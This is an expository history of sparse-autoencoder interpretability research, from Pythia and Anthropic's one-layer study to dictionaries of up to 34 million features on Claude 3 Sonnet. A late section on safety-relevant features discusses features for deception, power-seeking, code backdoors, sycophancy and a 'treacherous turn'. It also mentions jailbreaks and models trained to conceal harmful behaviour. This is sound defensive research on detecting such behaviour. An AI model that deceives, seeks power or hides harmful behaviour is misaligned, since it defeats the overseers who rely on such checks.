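Sparse features have exactly that kind of lopsided distribution, zero most of the time and occasionally large, so ICA was the most serious competitor.

The autoencoder's features did clearly better than the alternatives in the early layers. Their advantage then shrank, until they were about level with ICA in layer 4 and barely ahead of the alternatives in the last layer. Cunningham and colleagues offered two explanations. The method may work less well deeper in a network, or later features may be harder for a language model to describe from examples of where they fire, because they are best understood by their effect on the output. They had some evidence for the latter, a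 last-layer feature that promotes closing brackets and makes good sense on inspection, but one feature isn't enough to decide between the two explanations.

The comparison also has weaknesses. The coordinates of the residual stream were easy to beat, since they turned out to be no more interpretable than random directions, and the team ran ICA on only about 4 million activations because it converged slowly. When the team scored descriptions on random passages alone, all the scores dropped, but the autoencoder's features still scored higher than the others, especially in early layers.

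One result complicates the link to superposition, the hypothesis that models represent more features than they have dimensions. Dictionaries with fewer features than the activation had dimensions scored about as well per feature as larger ones, although the larger ones reconstructed activations more accurately and so explained more in total.

They had more trouble with MLP layers. Many features there were more interpretable than neurons, but in the middle and later layers a large share of the dictionary's features died. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half the features might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons.

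### The indirect-object test

The team tested whether the model uses its features by editing a few of them to try to change its behaviour. They used a task that others had already studied in detail. In a sentence where Alice and Bob go to the store and Alice gives a snack to someone, the model should predict "Bob", the indirect object.

Cunningham and colleagues first ran Pythia-410M on a version with a different name, say Vanessa in place of Bob, and saved the strength of every feature at one layer. Then they ran the original sentence and moved a chosen set of features to the saved strengths:

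new activation = x + Σ (saved strength − current strength) × direction

where x is the original activation and the sum runs over the chosen features. The model finished its computation from there. The team measured how far its predictions still were from those for the Vanessa sentence, using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. An automated search over 50 examples ranked the features, so that they could edit the most useful ones first.

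At layer 11, Cunningham and colleagues needed fewer and smaller edits to reach a given KL divergence with dictionary features than with PCA components. An autoencoder trained with no sparsity penalty gave no such advantage, which suggests that sparsity was responsible. With the sparser dictionaries, some divergence remained even after every feature was edited, because the edits change only the part of the activation that the dictionary can rebuild and leave the original sentence's reconstruction error in place. PCA doesn't have this limit. The test covers one simple behaviour, and they said more work was needed to know whether the result holds for others.

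They also traced connections between layers, starting from the closing-bracket feature. They took 20 passages where it fired at half its maximum or more, removed each feature of the previous layer in turn, and kept those whose removal weakened the bracket feature most. Repeating this gave a small tree of features, including earlier ones that responded to contexts such as dates and acronyms. This was a preliminary demonstration of how features could replace neurons in the study of circuits.

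The paper also countered Conjecture's worry about compute, at least for small models, reporting that the method needed orders of magnitude less than training the original models. The peer-reviewed version appeared at ICLR in 2024, with Huben listed first.

### Anthropic's route

Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer transformer on 4 October, 19 days after the Pythia preprint. They had been working on superposition along several lines since *Toy Models*. In a note in the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic publishes its interpretability research, Adam Jermyn, Adly Templeton and colleagues recalled that their work on dictionary learning began with a model trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, because they expected it to be easier than language.

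Anthropic gave up on one of the other approaches, training models without superposition, after Brian Chen produced models whose neurons mostly fired one at a time and were still polysemantic. Bricken and colleagues explained this with an example of a single neuron that can only be on or off. Suppose four features, A to D, occur equally often and never together, and each is followed by a different token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, about 0.69. Training will therefore favor the polysemantic neuron because it gives a lower loss.

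Other attempts from this period ran into similar difficulties. Elhage and colleagues had designed an activation function called SoLU to align features with individual neurons. It made some neurons easier to interpret but apparently made others harder. Jermyn and colleagues found a task on which networks with interpretable neurons did as well as networks with polysemantic ones. This raised hopes of steering training towards interpretable neurons, but the result turned out to be peculiar to that task. Wes Gurnee and colleagues used sparse linear probes to look for features in existing models. They found some convincing examples of features that may be in superposition, but a probe needs labels, so it can only find features researchers already have in mind.

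Standard dictionary-learning algorithms overfitted badly in Anthropic's tests, which left the sparse autoencoder. Bricken was the first to implement it there and argued for it.

### How independent were they?

Bricken and colleagues wrote that the interim reports had "independently investigated" sparse autoencoders in response to *Toy Models*. But nobody came to the general idea on their own in 2022 or 2023, because everyone involved was responding to that same Anthropic paper, which had already proposed dictionary learning as a solution.

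The groups were also in touch throughout. Bricken commented on a draft of Conjecture's report. An earlier paper of his had found that autoencoders learn sparse features when noise is added to their inputs, and Conjecture confirmed in an appendix that these autoencoders also recover the true features. Jermyn commented on drafts of the Pythia paper, and Cunningham, Smith, Huben and Ewart gave feedback on Anthropic's paper.

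It is harder to tell whether Anthropic got the sparse autoencoder from Conjecture. In the comments under the interim report, an Anthropic researcher wrote that they had recently been working on very similar things, also training autoencoders on activations, but with more attention to real data. This suggests that Anthropic's work had already started. But the person who introduced the method there had also read Conjecture's draft, and neither account gives a date for his first implementation. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, posted on 7 October, a co-author of the Pythia paper wrote that both teams had followed Conjecture's lead, but didn't know how directly the report had inspired Anthropic.

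Conjecture was the first to publish an attempt to resolve superposition with a sparse autoencoder, though Anthropic was probably already trying one. The Pythia paper directly continues Conjecture's project and shares one of its authors. The credit given in the later papers largely matches this account. Cunningham and colleagues wrote that Conjecture's report had motivated their work, and they cited Yun and colleagues as a similar approach. Bricken and colleagues said that Sharkey's team deserved credit for focusing on the sparse autoencoder when Anthropic was exploring it as one of several options, but they wrongly described Conjecture's six-layer model as having one layer.

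Sharkey later guessed that the interim report had sped up this line of research by only 0.1 to 4 months. By then, one reader reviewing the report on the forum had already confused the order of the papers. The reader corrected the review after a reply pointed out that neither Conjecture's report nor the Pythia paper could be a reproduction of Anthropic's results.

Although their ideas were not independent, the two teams ran separate experiments on language models, writing their own code and studying different models and different parts of them. Cunningham and colleagues studied the residual stream of Pythia models with 6 and 24 layers. Anthropic studied the MLP layer of a one-layer model, trained its dictionaries on far more activations, and resampled dead features, which Cunningham and colleagues didn't do. Both teams found interpretable features, which is decent evidence that the method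 doesn't depend on one lab's code or one kind of activation. It is weaker evidence that the features are the models' own, because both teams used an L1 penalty and scored features with versions of OpenAI's procedure, and a bias in the penalty or the scoring would have affected both sets of results.

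## What Anthropic's one-layer study showed in October 2023

Bricken and colleagues tested their features in more ways than the Pythia team had. Several tests measured how a feature affects the model's predictions. The autoencoder isn't trained on those predictions, so a bias in the L1 penalty can't easily explain good results on these tests.

The team first hoped to avoid dictionaries by training models without superposition. Even a model too weak for practical use would have been worth studying if each of its neurons represented a single feature. They gave up the idea because training favours neurons that represent several features. In their example with four features and one on-off neuron, the loss is about 0.8 if the neuron represents one feature and about 0.7 if it represents several.

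The mixed neuron has the lower loss because language models train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. Under squared error, the clean neuron gets one feature right and has an error of ⅔ on each of the other three, for an average of ½. The mixed neuron has an error of ½ on all four, so the two tie. Sparse autoencoders train on squared error, which Bricken and colleagues thought would help keep the dictionary's features from mixing. They preferred an autoencoder to stronger algorithms partly because those might recover features that the transformer can't access.

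### The model and its dictionaries

The transformer has a single block, with 512 MLP neurons and a 128-dimensional residual stream. The team trained it on 100 billion tokens, far more than such a small model would normally get, hoping that long training would produce cleaner representations. A small model also probably has fewer true features, so a dictionary that takes little compute to train might cover most of them.

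Anthropic's researchers trained a second transformer that differed from the first only in its random starting weights, and trained matching dictionaries on both models. The dictionaries ranged from 512 features, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. Most of the analysis concerns one dictionary of 4,096 features, and the claims about its typical feature cover only the 3,636 that were neither dead nor extremely rare.

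### The Arabic-script feature

One feature in this dictionary responds to text in Arabic script, including Farsi and Urdu. The feature was convenient to test because software can recognise the script from its character codes. For each token, the team estimated how much more likely the text was in Arabic-script writing than in the data as a whole. They used this estimate as an independent check on when the feature should fire.

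Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the data but 81% of the tokens on which the Arabic script feature fires, about 600 times its share of the data. That 81% is an average over all activations, and the share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when its activation is above 5. Weak activations matter less because a feature's effect on the logits is proportional to its activation, but the other text among them may be a sign that the learned direction is slightly off. A direction at a small angle to the model's true feature would also respond weakly to other features.

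The feature also misses some Arabic. It doesn't fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, and when the tokenizer splits a character into two tokens, it fires only on the second. Other features in the dictionary fire on the tokens it misses. Across about 40 million tokens, the feature's activation had a correlation of 0.74 with the independent check.

To test how the feature affects predictions, the team multiplied its direction by the weights that lead to the output. Most tokens' logits barely changed, but those of a separate group, mostly Arabic characters and pieces of them, rose clearly. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters and better at predicting a full stop. When the team held the feature at its highest observed value, the model wrote Arabic script.

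"Towards Monosemanticity" also tested whether the Arabic-script feature was just a single neuron. The researchers looked at the 20 strongest examples for each of the 512 neurons and found Arabic script in only one of them. At least 27 neurons contribute noticeably to the feature's direction, and the three largest contributions are negative. The neuron whose activity best matches the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages. Under superposition, sharing a neuron this way causes little interference because a text is rarely in two of those languages at once. Neel Nanda's replication on another one-layer model found that 92% of the feature directions were also spread over many neurons.

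Finally, the team looked for a counterpart in the second transformer. The closest feature there also responds to Arabic script, and the two have a correlation of 0.91. Bricken and colleagues ran the same tests on three more features, for DNA sequences, Hebrew script, and base64, an encoding that writes data as a string of letters, digits and two symbols.

| Feature | Correlation with the independent check | Correlation with its counterpart in the second model |
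|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| DNA sequences | 0.8 | 0.92 |
| Hebrew script | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Base64 | 0.38 | 0.85 |

The figure for base64 is low partly because the check also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have a separate feature in the dictionary. The team said they had picked these four features because they were easy to test. Nobody could write a comparable check for a feature such as one that responds to text about fantasy games.

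### The typical feature

To find out whether the rest of the dictionary was as good, co-author Adam Jermyn rated a random sample of features and neurons blind. He formed a hypothesis about each unit, then scored his confidence in it, how well the examples and promoted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was, for a maximum of 14 points. He scored 412 activation intervals, each a slice of the range between zero and a unit's maximum activation. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, meaning that he couldn't form a hypothesis about the typical neuron.

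The gap is very large, but it comes from a single rater who had helped write the scoring rules. Blinding may also have been less effective than usual, because a rater who sees a set of unrelated texts can guess that the unit is a neuron. Jermyn's ratings also fell for the weaker intervals, as they would if many features were slightly off, like the Arabic one.

In an automated test, Claude described each feature and then predicted its activation on 60 unseen nine-token snippets. These predictions also matched features much better than neurons. The result depends on how the team chose the snippets, about half of which came from places where the feature fires. When the team reweighted the tokens to reflect ordinary text, which mostly rewards predicting zero, many features' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less.

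Another test did not depend on a choice of passages. Claude received a description of a feature or neuron and a list of tokens, half random and half among those the feature or neuron promoted most, and had to pick out the promoted ones. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, against 50% for guessing. The success is modest, but the descriptions came mostly from where features fire, so it is some evidence that they also capture which tokens features promote.

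The team felt least able to answer how much of the layer the features account for. Loss recovered was 79% for the 4,096-feature dictionary and 94.5% for the one with 131,072 features. These figures count every feature, including those nobody can interpret. The team also expected each further percentage point to take more and more features to explain. In side experiments whose data they didn't publish, they reached similarly high percentages by training a transformer with a small MLP layer from scratch. A dictionary could therefore score well while missing much of what the 512 neurons do.

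### The shuffled model

To check whether a dictionary simply finds patterns in the text, the team also trained one on a copy of the transformer with shuffled weights. They randomly reordered the entries within each weight matrix, which kept the distribution of individual weights but destroyed the structure learned in training.

Many of the shuffled model's features fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", wherever it appeared. Others fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable material, such as code or LaTeX, and the team could make little sense of them. Because of the single-token features, the shuffled model had a higher median description score than the real one. When Bricken and colleagues excluded those features, the real model's features scored higher, and the shuffled model's looked about as interpretable as polysemantic neurons.

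Jermyn's ratings also favoured the real model, but his rules gave points for sensible effects on the output, which a shuffled model can't have. The evidence that the features are specific to the trained model therefore comes mainly from their effects on predictions, such as the test of promoted tokens, where the shuffled model scored at chance. Heap, Lawson and colleagues later studied the problem across a wide range of Pythia models in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025).

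### Feature splitting

Larger dictionaries have more features for the same subject. The 512-feature dictionary has one feature for base64, which fires on all of it. The 4,096-feature dictionary has three, and the 16,384-feature dictionary has many more. The team called this feature splitting.

The three base64 features at first looked redundant, but they fire on different inputs. One fires mainly on letters and another on digits. Both promote nearly the same tokens, except that the digit feature promotes digits much less. This is because the tokenizer merges neighbouring digits into one token, so after a token consisting of a single digit, the next token can't start with another digit. The third feature fires on base64 that encodes ordinary text. The team had not thought to look for this distinction, and found it only after noticing that the feature responded strongly to a string that decodes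 to six spaces.

Splitting also makes features' effects on the output more specific. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing promotes general words such as "denominator" and "theorem". In a larger dictionary, a narrower feature for "the" in machine-learning text promotes "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra promotes "quotient" and "subgroup". Features from a small dictionary can also merge in a larger one, so the families don't form a neat tree.

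Bricken and colleagues explained this by supposing that the model has many true features, which come in tight clusters. For example, features for full stops in different contexts all raise the probability of a space followed by a capital letter, so it makes sense for the model to give them similar directions. A small dictionary has too few entries to represent each true feature separately, so it learns a single blurred entry for each cluster. In the toy models of 2022, by contrast, features pushed each other apart into evenly spaced arrangements such as pentagons. The team concluded that this earlier picture had missed something crucial.

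Bricken and colleagues compared the number of features to a knob for adjusting resolution. If they are right, choosing the wrong dictionary size does little harm, because a small dictionary gives a usable summary and a large one adds detail. But they also raised the possibility that some features are continuous surfaces with several dimensions. Larger dictionaries could keep cutting such a surface into smaller pieces without limit, so there would be no correct number of features to find.

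Splitting also complicates the word "monosemantic" in the paper's title. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* (2026) lists several criteria researchers use for it, including firing on a coherent set of inputs, having a short description and resisting division into smaller parts, and argues that one unit can meet some and fail others. For example, the single base64 feature in the smallest dictionary has a two-word description but splits into three.

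### Comparing the two models

The Arabic feature's match was closer than average. For each feature in the 4,096-feature dictionary, the team found the feature in the second model whose activity was most similar, and the median correlation was 0.72. The same comparison between the two models' neurons gave 0.46. The features match more closely than the neurons do, although many features have no close match. Some of these may have split differently in the two dictionaries, and others may reflect real differences between the models.

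Features that fire on the same tokens can appear to have different effects. The two Arabic features' effects on the logits had a correlation of 0.23, because most tokens get small, apparently random changes that the team attributed to interference. In the most extreme pair, both features fire on abbreviations of journal names in citations, and their firing has a correlation of 0.98. Both promote the full stop that follows, but their effects on other tokens are so unrelated that the overall correlation between their effects is negative. When the team instead multiplied each feature's strength by its effect on the token that actually came next, features that fired similarly usually had similar effects too.

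Similar features appeared in a second transformer with different random starting weights, which is evidence that the features don't depend on one model's initialization. But both transformers had the same training text, so patterns that any dictionary would pick up from that text, such as the single-token features of the model with shuffled weights, would probably recur too. The team also noted resemblances to neurons in less closely related models. They had seen neurons for base64, hexadecimal and capital letters in earlier transformers with the SoLU activation function, and their features for places such as Canada and Australia loosely resemble neurons in models trained on images and text.

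### Features that take turns

Features in a one-layer model can affect each other through the text the model writes, even though there is no later MLP layer for them to feed into. One feature raises the probability of a token, the model writes it, and the new token activates another feature. The team compared these systems of features to finite-state automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states according to simple rules.

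Four features in the smallest dictionary can together generate simple HTML, the markup language of web pages. One fires on an opening angle bracket and promotes tag names such as "div". A second fires on the tag name and promotes the closing bracket. A third fires on the closing bracket and promotes line breaks and indentation. The fourth fires on those and promotes a new opening bracket, which restarts the cycle. However, the tag-name feature can also promote "href", which begins a link address, and none of the four covers what follows it.

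The model learned to predict the next token in real documents, not to make these features work together. They link up because real HTML follows this order. In a larger dictionary, the team found a similar chain that reproduces part of a standard legal disclaimer from software licences, which the model had apparently memorised. They were surprised to find something so specific in a layer of 512 neurons, and took it as a sign of how much so few neurons can store through superposition.

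### What one layer can't show

The model's simplicity made most of these tests possible, but it also limits what they can show. With a single MLP layer, every feature acts almost directly on the output, so researchers can see both what activates a feature and how it affects the output. Features in the middle of a deep network may matter only through what later layers do with them. Researchers also couldn't use a one-layer model to test whether features can be followed from one MLP layer to the next. The model may even be an unusually favourable case, because a nearly linear path to the output makes it more likely to store features as directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged this, and relied on Cunningham and colleagues for evidence that the method also works on deeper models. It was also unclear whether attention layers hold features in superposition.

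The team also didn't know whether the method would scale to larger models. For an MLP layer with 10,000 neurons, a dictionary a hundred times as wide would need an autoencoder with about 20 billion parameters. Capturing rare features might require training it on a large part of the original model's text, and the team thought this could cost more than training the model itself. They had no scaling laws, formulas for how dictionary size and training data should grow with the model. Even with a perfect dictionary, a person or an AI system would still have to examine the features.

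In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recalled that scaling had been a major concern at the time of the one-layer study. The team said publicly that the next main obstacle was engineering rather than science, but Anthropic later acknowledged that there had also been a scientific risk. Large models behave differently from small ones, so the technique might not have worked on them.

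## Dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet

On 21 May 2024, Templeton and colleagues reported that the technique worked on a commercial model. They had trained three sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic's middle-sized model, using the fine-tuned version that customers had at the time. The largest dictionary had 33,554,432 features, 256 times as many as the largest one for the one-layer transformer. Anthropic kept Sonnet's size secret, so outsiders can't calculate the number of features per dimension.

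The group posted the paper to the preprint server arXiv in May 2026, still dated 2024. That version adds an abstract and section numbers, and replaces the interactive figures with static ones. The values reported for the three dictionaries are unchanged.

### The route from one layer

Anthropic's team worked on several smaller models first. Early in 2024, they reported in the Transformer Circuits Thread that they had applied dictionary learning to the MLP activations of an eight-layer transformer and found interesting features. In wide dictionaries, however, most features ended up hardly ever firing. In the February issue of *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal lab notes, the team attributed this to the L1 penalty, which can silence a feature before it has found a useful direction. A feature without a useful direction makes the reconstruction worse whenever it fires, so training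 keeps lowering its weights until it almost never fires.

Anthropic tried "ghost grads" early on, an extra training signal for dead features that helped a lot in one-layer models but made little difference in larger ones. It also tried to reduce shrinkage with a penalty that levels off as a feature gets stronger, so that it does not push strong features to shrink. Autoencoders trained this way had a better combination of L0 and loss recovered, often by a wide margin. But their features were much harder to interpret, and the most active ones fired on more than a tenth of all tokens. Anthropic set the idea aside without knowing why it had failed.

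In the April issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team described a recipe that scaled better. The main change was to the loss:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + f₃‖d₃‖ + …)

where ‖dᵢ‖ is the length of feature i's direction. The 2023 recipe had to fix every length at 1 to stop training from escaping the penalty, but the new loss closes that loophole by itself. A strength of 2 on a direction of length 1 costs 2λ, and so does a strength of 1 on a direction of length 2. Training can therefore choose the lengths freely, and researchers treat the product f‖d‖ as the feature's strength.

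The team also rescaled each set of activations by a constant, so that a given λ would have the same effect in transformers of different sizes, and raised λ gradually from zero over the first 5% of training. For large dictionaries, the old method had often produced a higher loss, many dead features or many nearly identical ones. With the new method, the loss kept falling as the dictionary grew to several million features, and fewer than 1% of features ended up dead. Anthropic believed the new penalty mattered most, but hadn't tested every change separately.

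### Choosing the middle of the model

Templeton and colleagues trained all three autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet. They expected to find abstract features there, and the residual stream has fewer numbers per token than an MLP layer, so an autoencoder takes less compute to train and run.

They also hoped that using the residual stream would partly avoid a problem they called cross-layer superposition. Training puts little pressure on a transformer to compute each feature in a single layer, so several MLP layers may each compute part of one. A dictionary trained on one of those layers would then capture only a fragment of the feature. The residual stream contains the sum of the parts computed in earlier layers, but not the parts that later layers add, and the team didn't know how to deal with those.

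### Dividing a compute budget

The compute needed to train an autoencoder grows in proportion to the number of features times the number of training steps. A fixed amount of compute therefore allows either a wide dictionary with short training or a narrower one with longer training. To avoid finding the right balance by trial and error on Sonnet, the team worked out scaling laws, which the one-layer study had lacked. They used a series of small runs to predict the results of a large one, as developers of language models do. The April notes describe such a study on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer.

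For Sonnet's autoencoders, the team varied the number of features and training steps, held the other settings fixed, and recorded the lowest loss at each amount of compute. That loss fell approximately as a power law, meaning that each doubling of compute reduced it by about the same proportion. The best numbers of features and training steps also grew as power laws, with features growing somewhat faster. The team used these trends to set the number of training steps for the 34-million-feature run. They extrapolated the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) in the same way, then tried a narrow range of values around the extrapolated one.

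These scaling laws find the lowest loss for a given amount of compute, which is useful only if a low loss goes with good features. Templeton and colleagues found that it usually did at λ = 5, the value they used for Sonnet, but called the loss an imperfect proxy. Anthropic's own notes also contained reasons for doubt. The tanh penalty had improved the standard scores but made the features worse. In another case, the team halved the number of features and doubled the training time, which took the same compute. The reconstruction error and the sum of strengths changed by less than 1%, but L0 fell by 30%, so a reader would have far fewer active features to examine. A scaling law based only on the loss would treat the two runs as nearly equal.

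### How many features were live

All three dictionaries had fewer than 300 features active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. The team called a feature dead if it never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. The last column is the size of each dictionary multiplied by its share of live features.

| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Live, approximately |
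|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 11.7 million |

The 34-million-feature dictionary had about 12 million live features. The other nearly 22 million were dead, meaning they never activated in a test sample of 10 million tokens. The dictionary was eight times as large as the next one but had only 4.3 times as many live features. The training method had left under 1% of features dead in earlier experiments, but it left far more dead at this size. Some of the dead features may only be rare, since a feature that activates once in 50 million tokens would probably count as dead in a sample of 10 million.

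The dictionaries also reconstructed Sonnet's activations less accurately than those of small models. In Anthropic's April tests, a dictionary of 131,072 features on the residual stream of a four-layer transformer, also trained with λ = 5, had a normalised error of about 16% with 33 features active per token. On Sonnet, up to 35% of the variance remained unexplained with several times as many features active. Loss recovered was 90% for the four-layer model, but Templeton and colleagues gave no such figure for Sonnet, so it is hard to tell how much the unexplained variance matters to the model's predictions.

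### Checking the descriptions

The one-layer study's independent check for Arabic script has no counterpart for a feature about neuroscience or tourist attractions. The team therefore asked Claude 3 Opus, a more capable Anthropic model, to compare each feature's description with the text on which it fired, using this scale:

- 0: the feature is irrelevant to the whole passage
- 1: it is only vaguely related, or related to text some distance away
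- 2: it is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to text nearby
- 3: it cleanly identifies the highlighted text

They did this with about 1,000 activations for each of four features, which respond to the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, popular tourist attractions and transport infrastructure. Strong activations consistently matched the feature's meaning well, but weak ones matched it less well. The Golden Gate feature activates weakly on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks, and the transport feature on repair instructions about which through-holes to use for a part. The model may use weak activations for loosely related ideas, or the dictionary may have learned a slightly wrong direction, as the one-layer team had suspected of the Arabic feature. The ratings don't show which explanation is right. The team picked the four features for their straightforward meanings,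 so they aren't a random sample of the dictionary.

High ratings mean that the concept is usually present when the feature fires, but not that the feature fires whenever the concept is present. The team found the latter much harder to measure because it requires an unbiased collection of texts about the concept. They made one basic check with the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article on the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Korean, Russian and Greek. In every case, the Golden Gate feature had the highest average activation of any feature.

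The four features also fire on relevant pictures, although the autoencoders were trained only on text. This is more persuasive than the ratings, because the autoencoders couldn't have learned from text alone to link a photograph of a bridge with the bridge's name, so that link must have come from Sonnet. The pictures were hand-picked, mostly from Wikimedia Commons, so they show that transfer happens but not how often.

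To test whether the features simply matched individual neurons, the team took a random subset of features from the smallest dictionary and compared each one with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of them, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. In the automated test from 2023, now run with Claude 3 Opus, 100 random features scored significantly better than 100 random neurons, and features also did better on the 0-to-3 scale. Neurons are a weak baseline, though, because researchers already knew they were hard to interpret. The team didn't repeat the stronger controls from 2023, such as independent component analysis or a model with shuffled weights.

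Some features were much more abstract than anything in the one-layer model. One fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose. It also fires on division by zero and on invalid input to a function. Another fires on the names of functions that perform addition. It fires on the name of a function "bar" if "bar" calls a second function that adds, but not if the second function multiplies.

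### Features in the middle of an answer

In April, Anthropic described a preliminary experiment that tested whether a four-layer model uses its features. Researchers set a feature's strength to zero or doubled it and measured the increase in the model's loss. The increase was larger than they would expect by chance from disturbances of similar size, which suggests that later layers use the features' directions.

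Templeton and colleagues examined Sonnet's features on individual questions. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. They removed each active feature in turn and measured the change in the gap between the logits of Sacramento, the right answer, and Albany, the model's most likely alternative. The five features with the largest effect respond to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, which roughly match the steps a person would take to find the answer.

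Removing features one at a time requires a separate run of the model for each, so the team also tested a quick estimate called attribution:

effect of feature i ≈ fᵢ (dᵢ · g)

Here g is the gradient, which measures how the gap between the two logits would respond to a small change in each number of the activation. On two prompts, including this one, the estimates had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measured effects, compared with only 0.12 for a feature's strength. The Lakers feature was only the 70th strongest on the prompt and the California feature the 97th, so a researcher who read just the most active features would have missed both.

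The team then asked instead for the biggest rival of Bryant's team. The Bryant and Lakers features still had the largest effects, but the California and Los Angeles features now had little effect, as one would hope. The team admitted that the example was somewhat cherry-picked. With other prompts, the most influential features mainly reflected the input or the output and showed no interesting intermediate steps, perhaps because the relevant computation happened before or after the middle layer.

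### Rare concepts need larger dictionaries

Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team could find features for only about 60% of the boroughs, even in the largest dictionary. That dictionary evidently lacks features for many things the model has learned.

The researchers tested which concepts have their own feature, using 100 to 200 names from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave Sonnet a prompt with each name, took the five features most active on the last token, and had Sonnet describe them. A person then judged whether any description singled out the concept. A feature described as representing mid-twentieth-century physicists would not count as a Richard Feynman feature, but one described as representing mid-twentieth-century physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would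 just qualify.

The larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts, and the cut-off was similar in all four categories. In each dictionary, a concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency in the training data was slightly below

1 / (number of live features)

This is about one token in a million for the smallest dictionary and about one in 12 million for the largest. When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of live features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided. They concluded that capturing a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live features.

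Larger dictionaries also need more training data. If an autoencoder needs a fixed number of examples of a concept to learn a feature for it, then the data needed for N features is proportional to N. Compute is proportional to features multiplied by training steps, so it would grow with N². Going from 12 million live features to a billion, a factor of about 85, would take about 7,000 times as much compute, even if the share of dead features got no worse. This is a rough extrapolation from three dictionaries, but it explains why the team didn't expect to reach a complete list of features just by using more compute.

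It is also unclear whether what matters is a concept's frequency in the autoencoders' training text or in Sonnet's. The two texts closely resembled each other, so a concept that was rare in one was rare in the other. The dictionary may lack a feature because the autoencoder was trained on too few examples, or because Sonnet has no separate direction for very rare concepts. A concept without its own feature can still be present in the reconstruction. For example, a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City.

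Larger dictionaries use some of their extra capacity for feature splitting, as in the one-layer study, rather than for rarer concepts. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Near these features, the two larger dictionaries also have a group of earthquake features with no counterpart in the smallest. The number of live features therefore doesn't show how many represent new subjects and how many result from splitting.

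### Features that might matter for safety

With millions of features to choose from, the team searched for ones connected with possible harms. They usually wrote prompts about the subject and looked for features that fired on all of them and stayed silent on unrelated prompts. For insecure code, they trained a simple classifier on feature activity in secure and vulnerable programs. Their finds include features for:

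- security vulnerabilities and backdoors in code
- deception, secrecy, manipulation and the desire to seize power
- sycophantic praise
- slurs, racist claims and gender stereotypes
- biological weapons, drug production and scam emails

The backdoor feature also fires on pictures of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a concealed USB drive. When the team clamped several of the features at high values, Sonnet's output changed to match.

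The labels can sound more alarming than the features are. "Treacherous turn" is an AI safety term for a system that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. But the texts that most strongly activate the feature with that label include complaints about a company that breaks its promises after a takeover and about prosecutors who go back on their word. The feature for biding one's time fires on film dialogue about revenge. Elhage and colleagues had argued in 2022 that any model that represents the world will have features for deception, and Templeton and colleagues thought nobody should be surprised to find them.

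In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the team warned that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A dangerous-sounding feature can even support safe behaviour. When someone asked Sonnet how to make methamphetamine, the feature that contributed most to the word "cannot" in its refusal was a general harmful-content feature, which fires on drugs, violence and abuse. Questions to Sonnet about itself, such as "How do you feel?", activated features for ghosts and souls, for insincere answers like "I'm fine", and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The team was similarly cautious about these results, since Sonnet might use a feature about emotions to tell the user that it has none.

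The team said they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety, only that many plausibly could be. They next wanted to know when the features fire, for instance during jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or in a model trained to conceal harmful behaviour. In the longer term, they hoped interpretability could test whether a model that seems safe in training will stay safe in use. That requires features to keep their meaning on unfamiliar inputs. It was encouraging that features transferred from text to pictures, and that the vulnerability feature fired on both insecure code and discussions of security. But the team also worried that a feature's effects might differ from what its activating texts suggest, and that a dictionary might group ideas about dishonesty or AI in a misleading way, though they had seen no evidence of either.

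### The limitations they listed

Some of the limitations were easy to fix. The autoencoders were trained on text, with no images and none of the conversations Anthropic had used to fine-tune Sonnet, so their training data was quite unlike what the model handles in use. Shrinkage was more serious. The team believed that it significantly harmed their autoencoders whatever their size, and the tanh penalty they tried as a remedy had failed.

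A deeper limitation was that Templeton and colleagues, like the one-layer team, had no satisfactory measure of a dictionary's quality, so they couldn't say how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. The scaling laws don't answer this, because they assume a loss function that already fixes the trade-off. In the abstract they added in 2026, the researchers said they still lacked rigorous methods to evaluate whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations.

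The team thought it had quite likely found orders of magnitude fewer features than exist, even in the one layer it studied. Finding every feature in every layer with its methods would take much more compute than training Sonnet had, which Anthropic's public announcement called "cost-prohibitive". The team suggested reducing the compute that autoencoders need by running only part of the network on each activation, or helping them learn from less data. To help them learn from less data, Anthropic's April notes had proposed a loss that also rewards features for affecting the model's output sparsely. In a brief trial on a one-layer transformer, the resulting features looked about as good as the usual ones.

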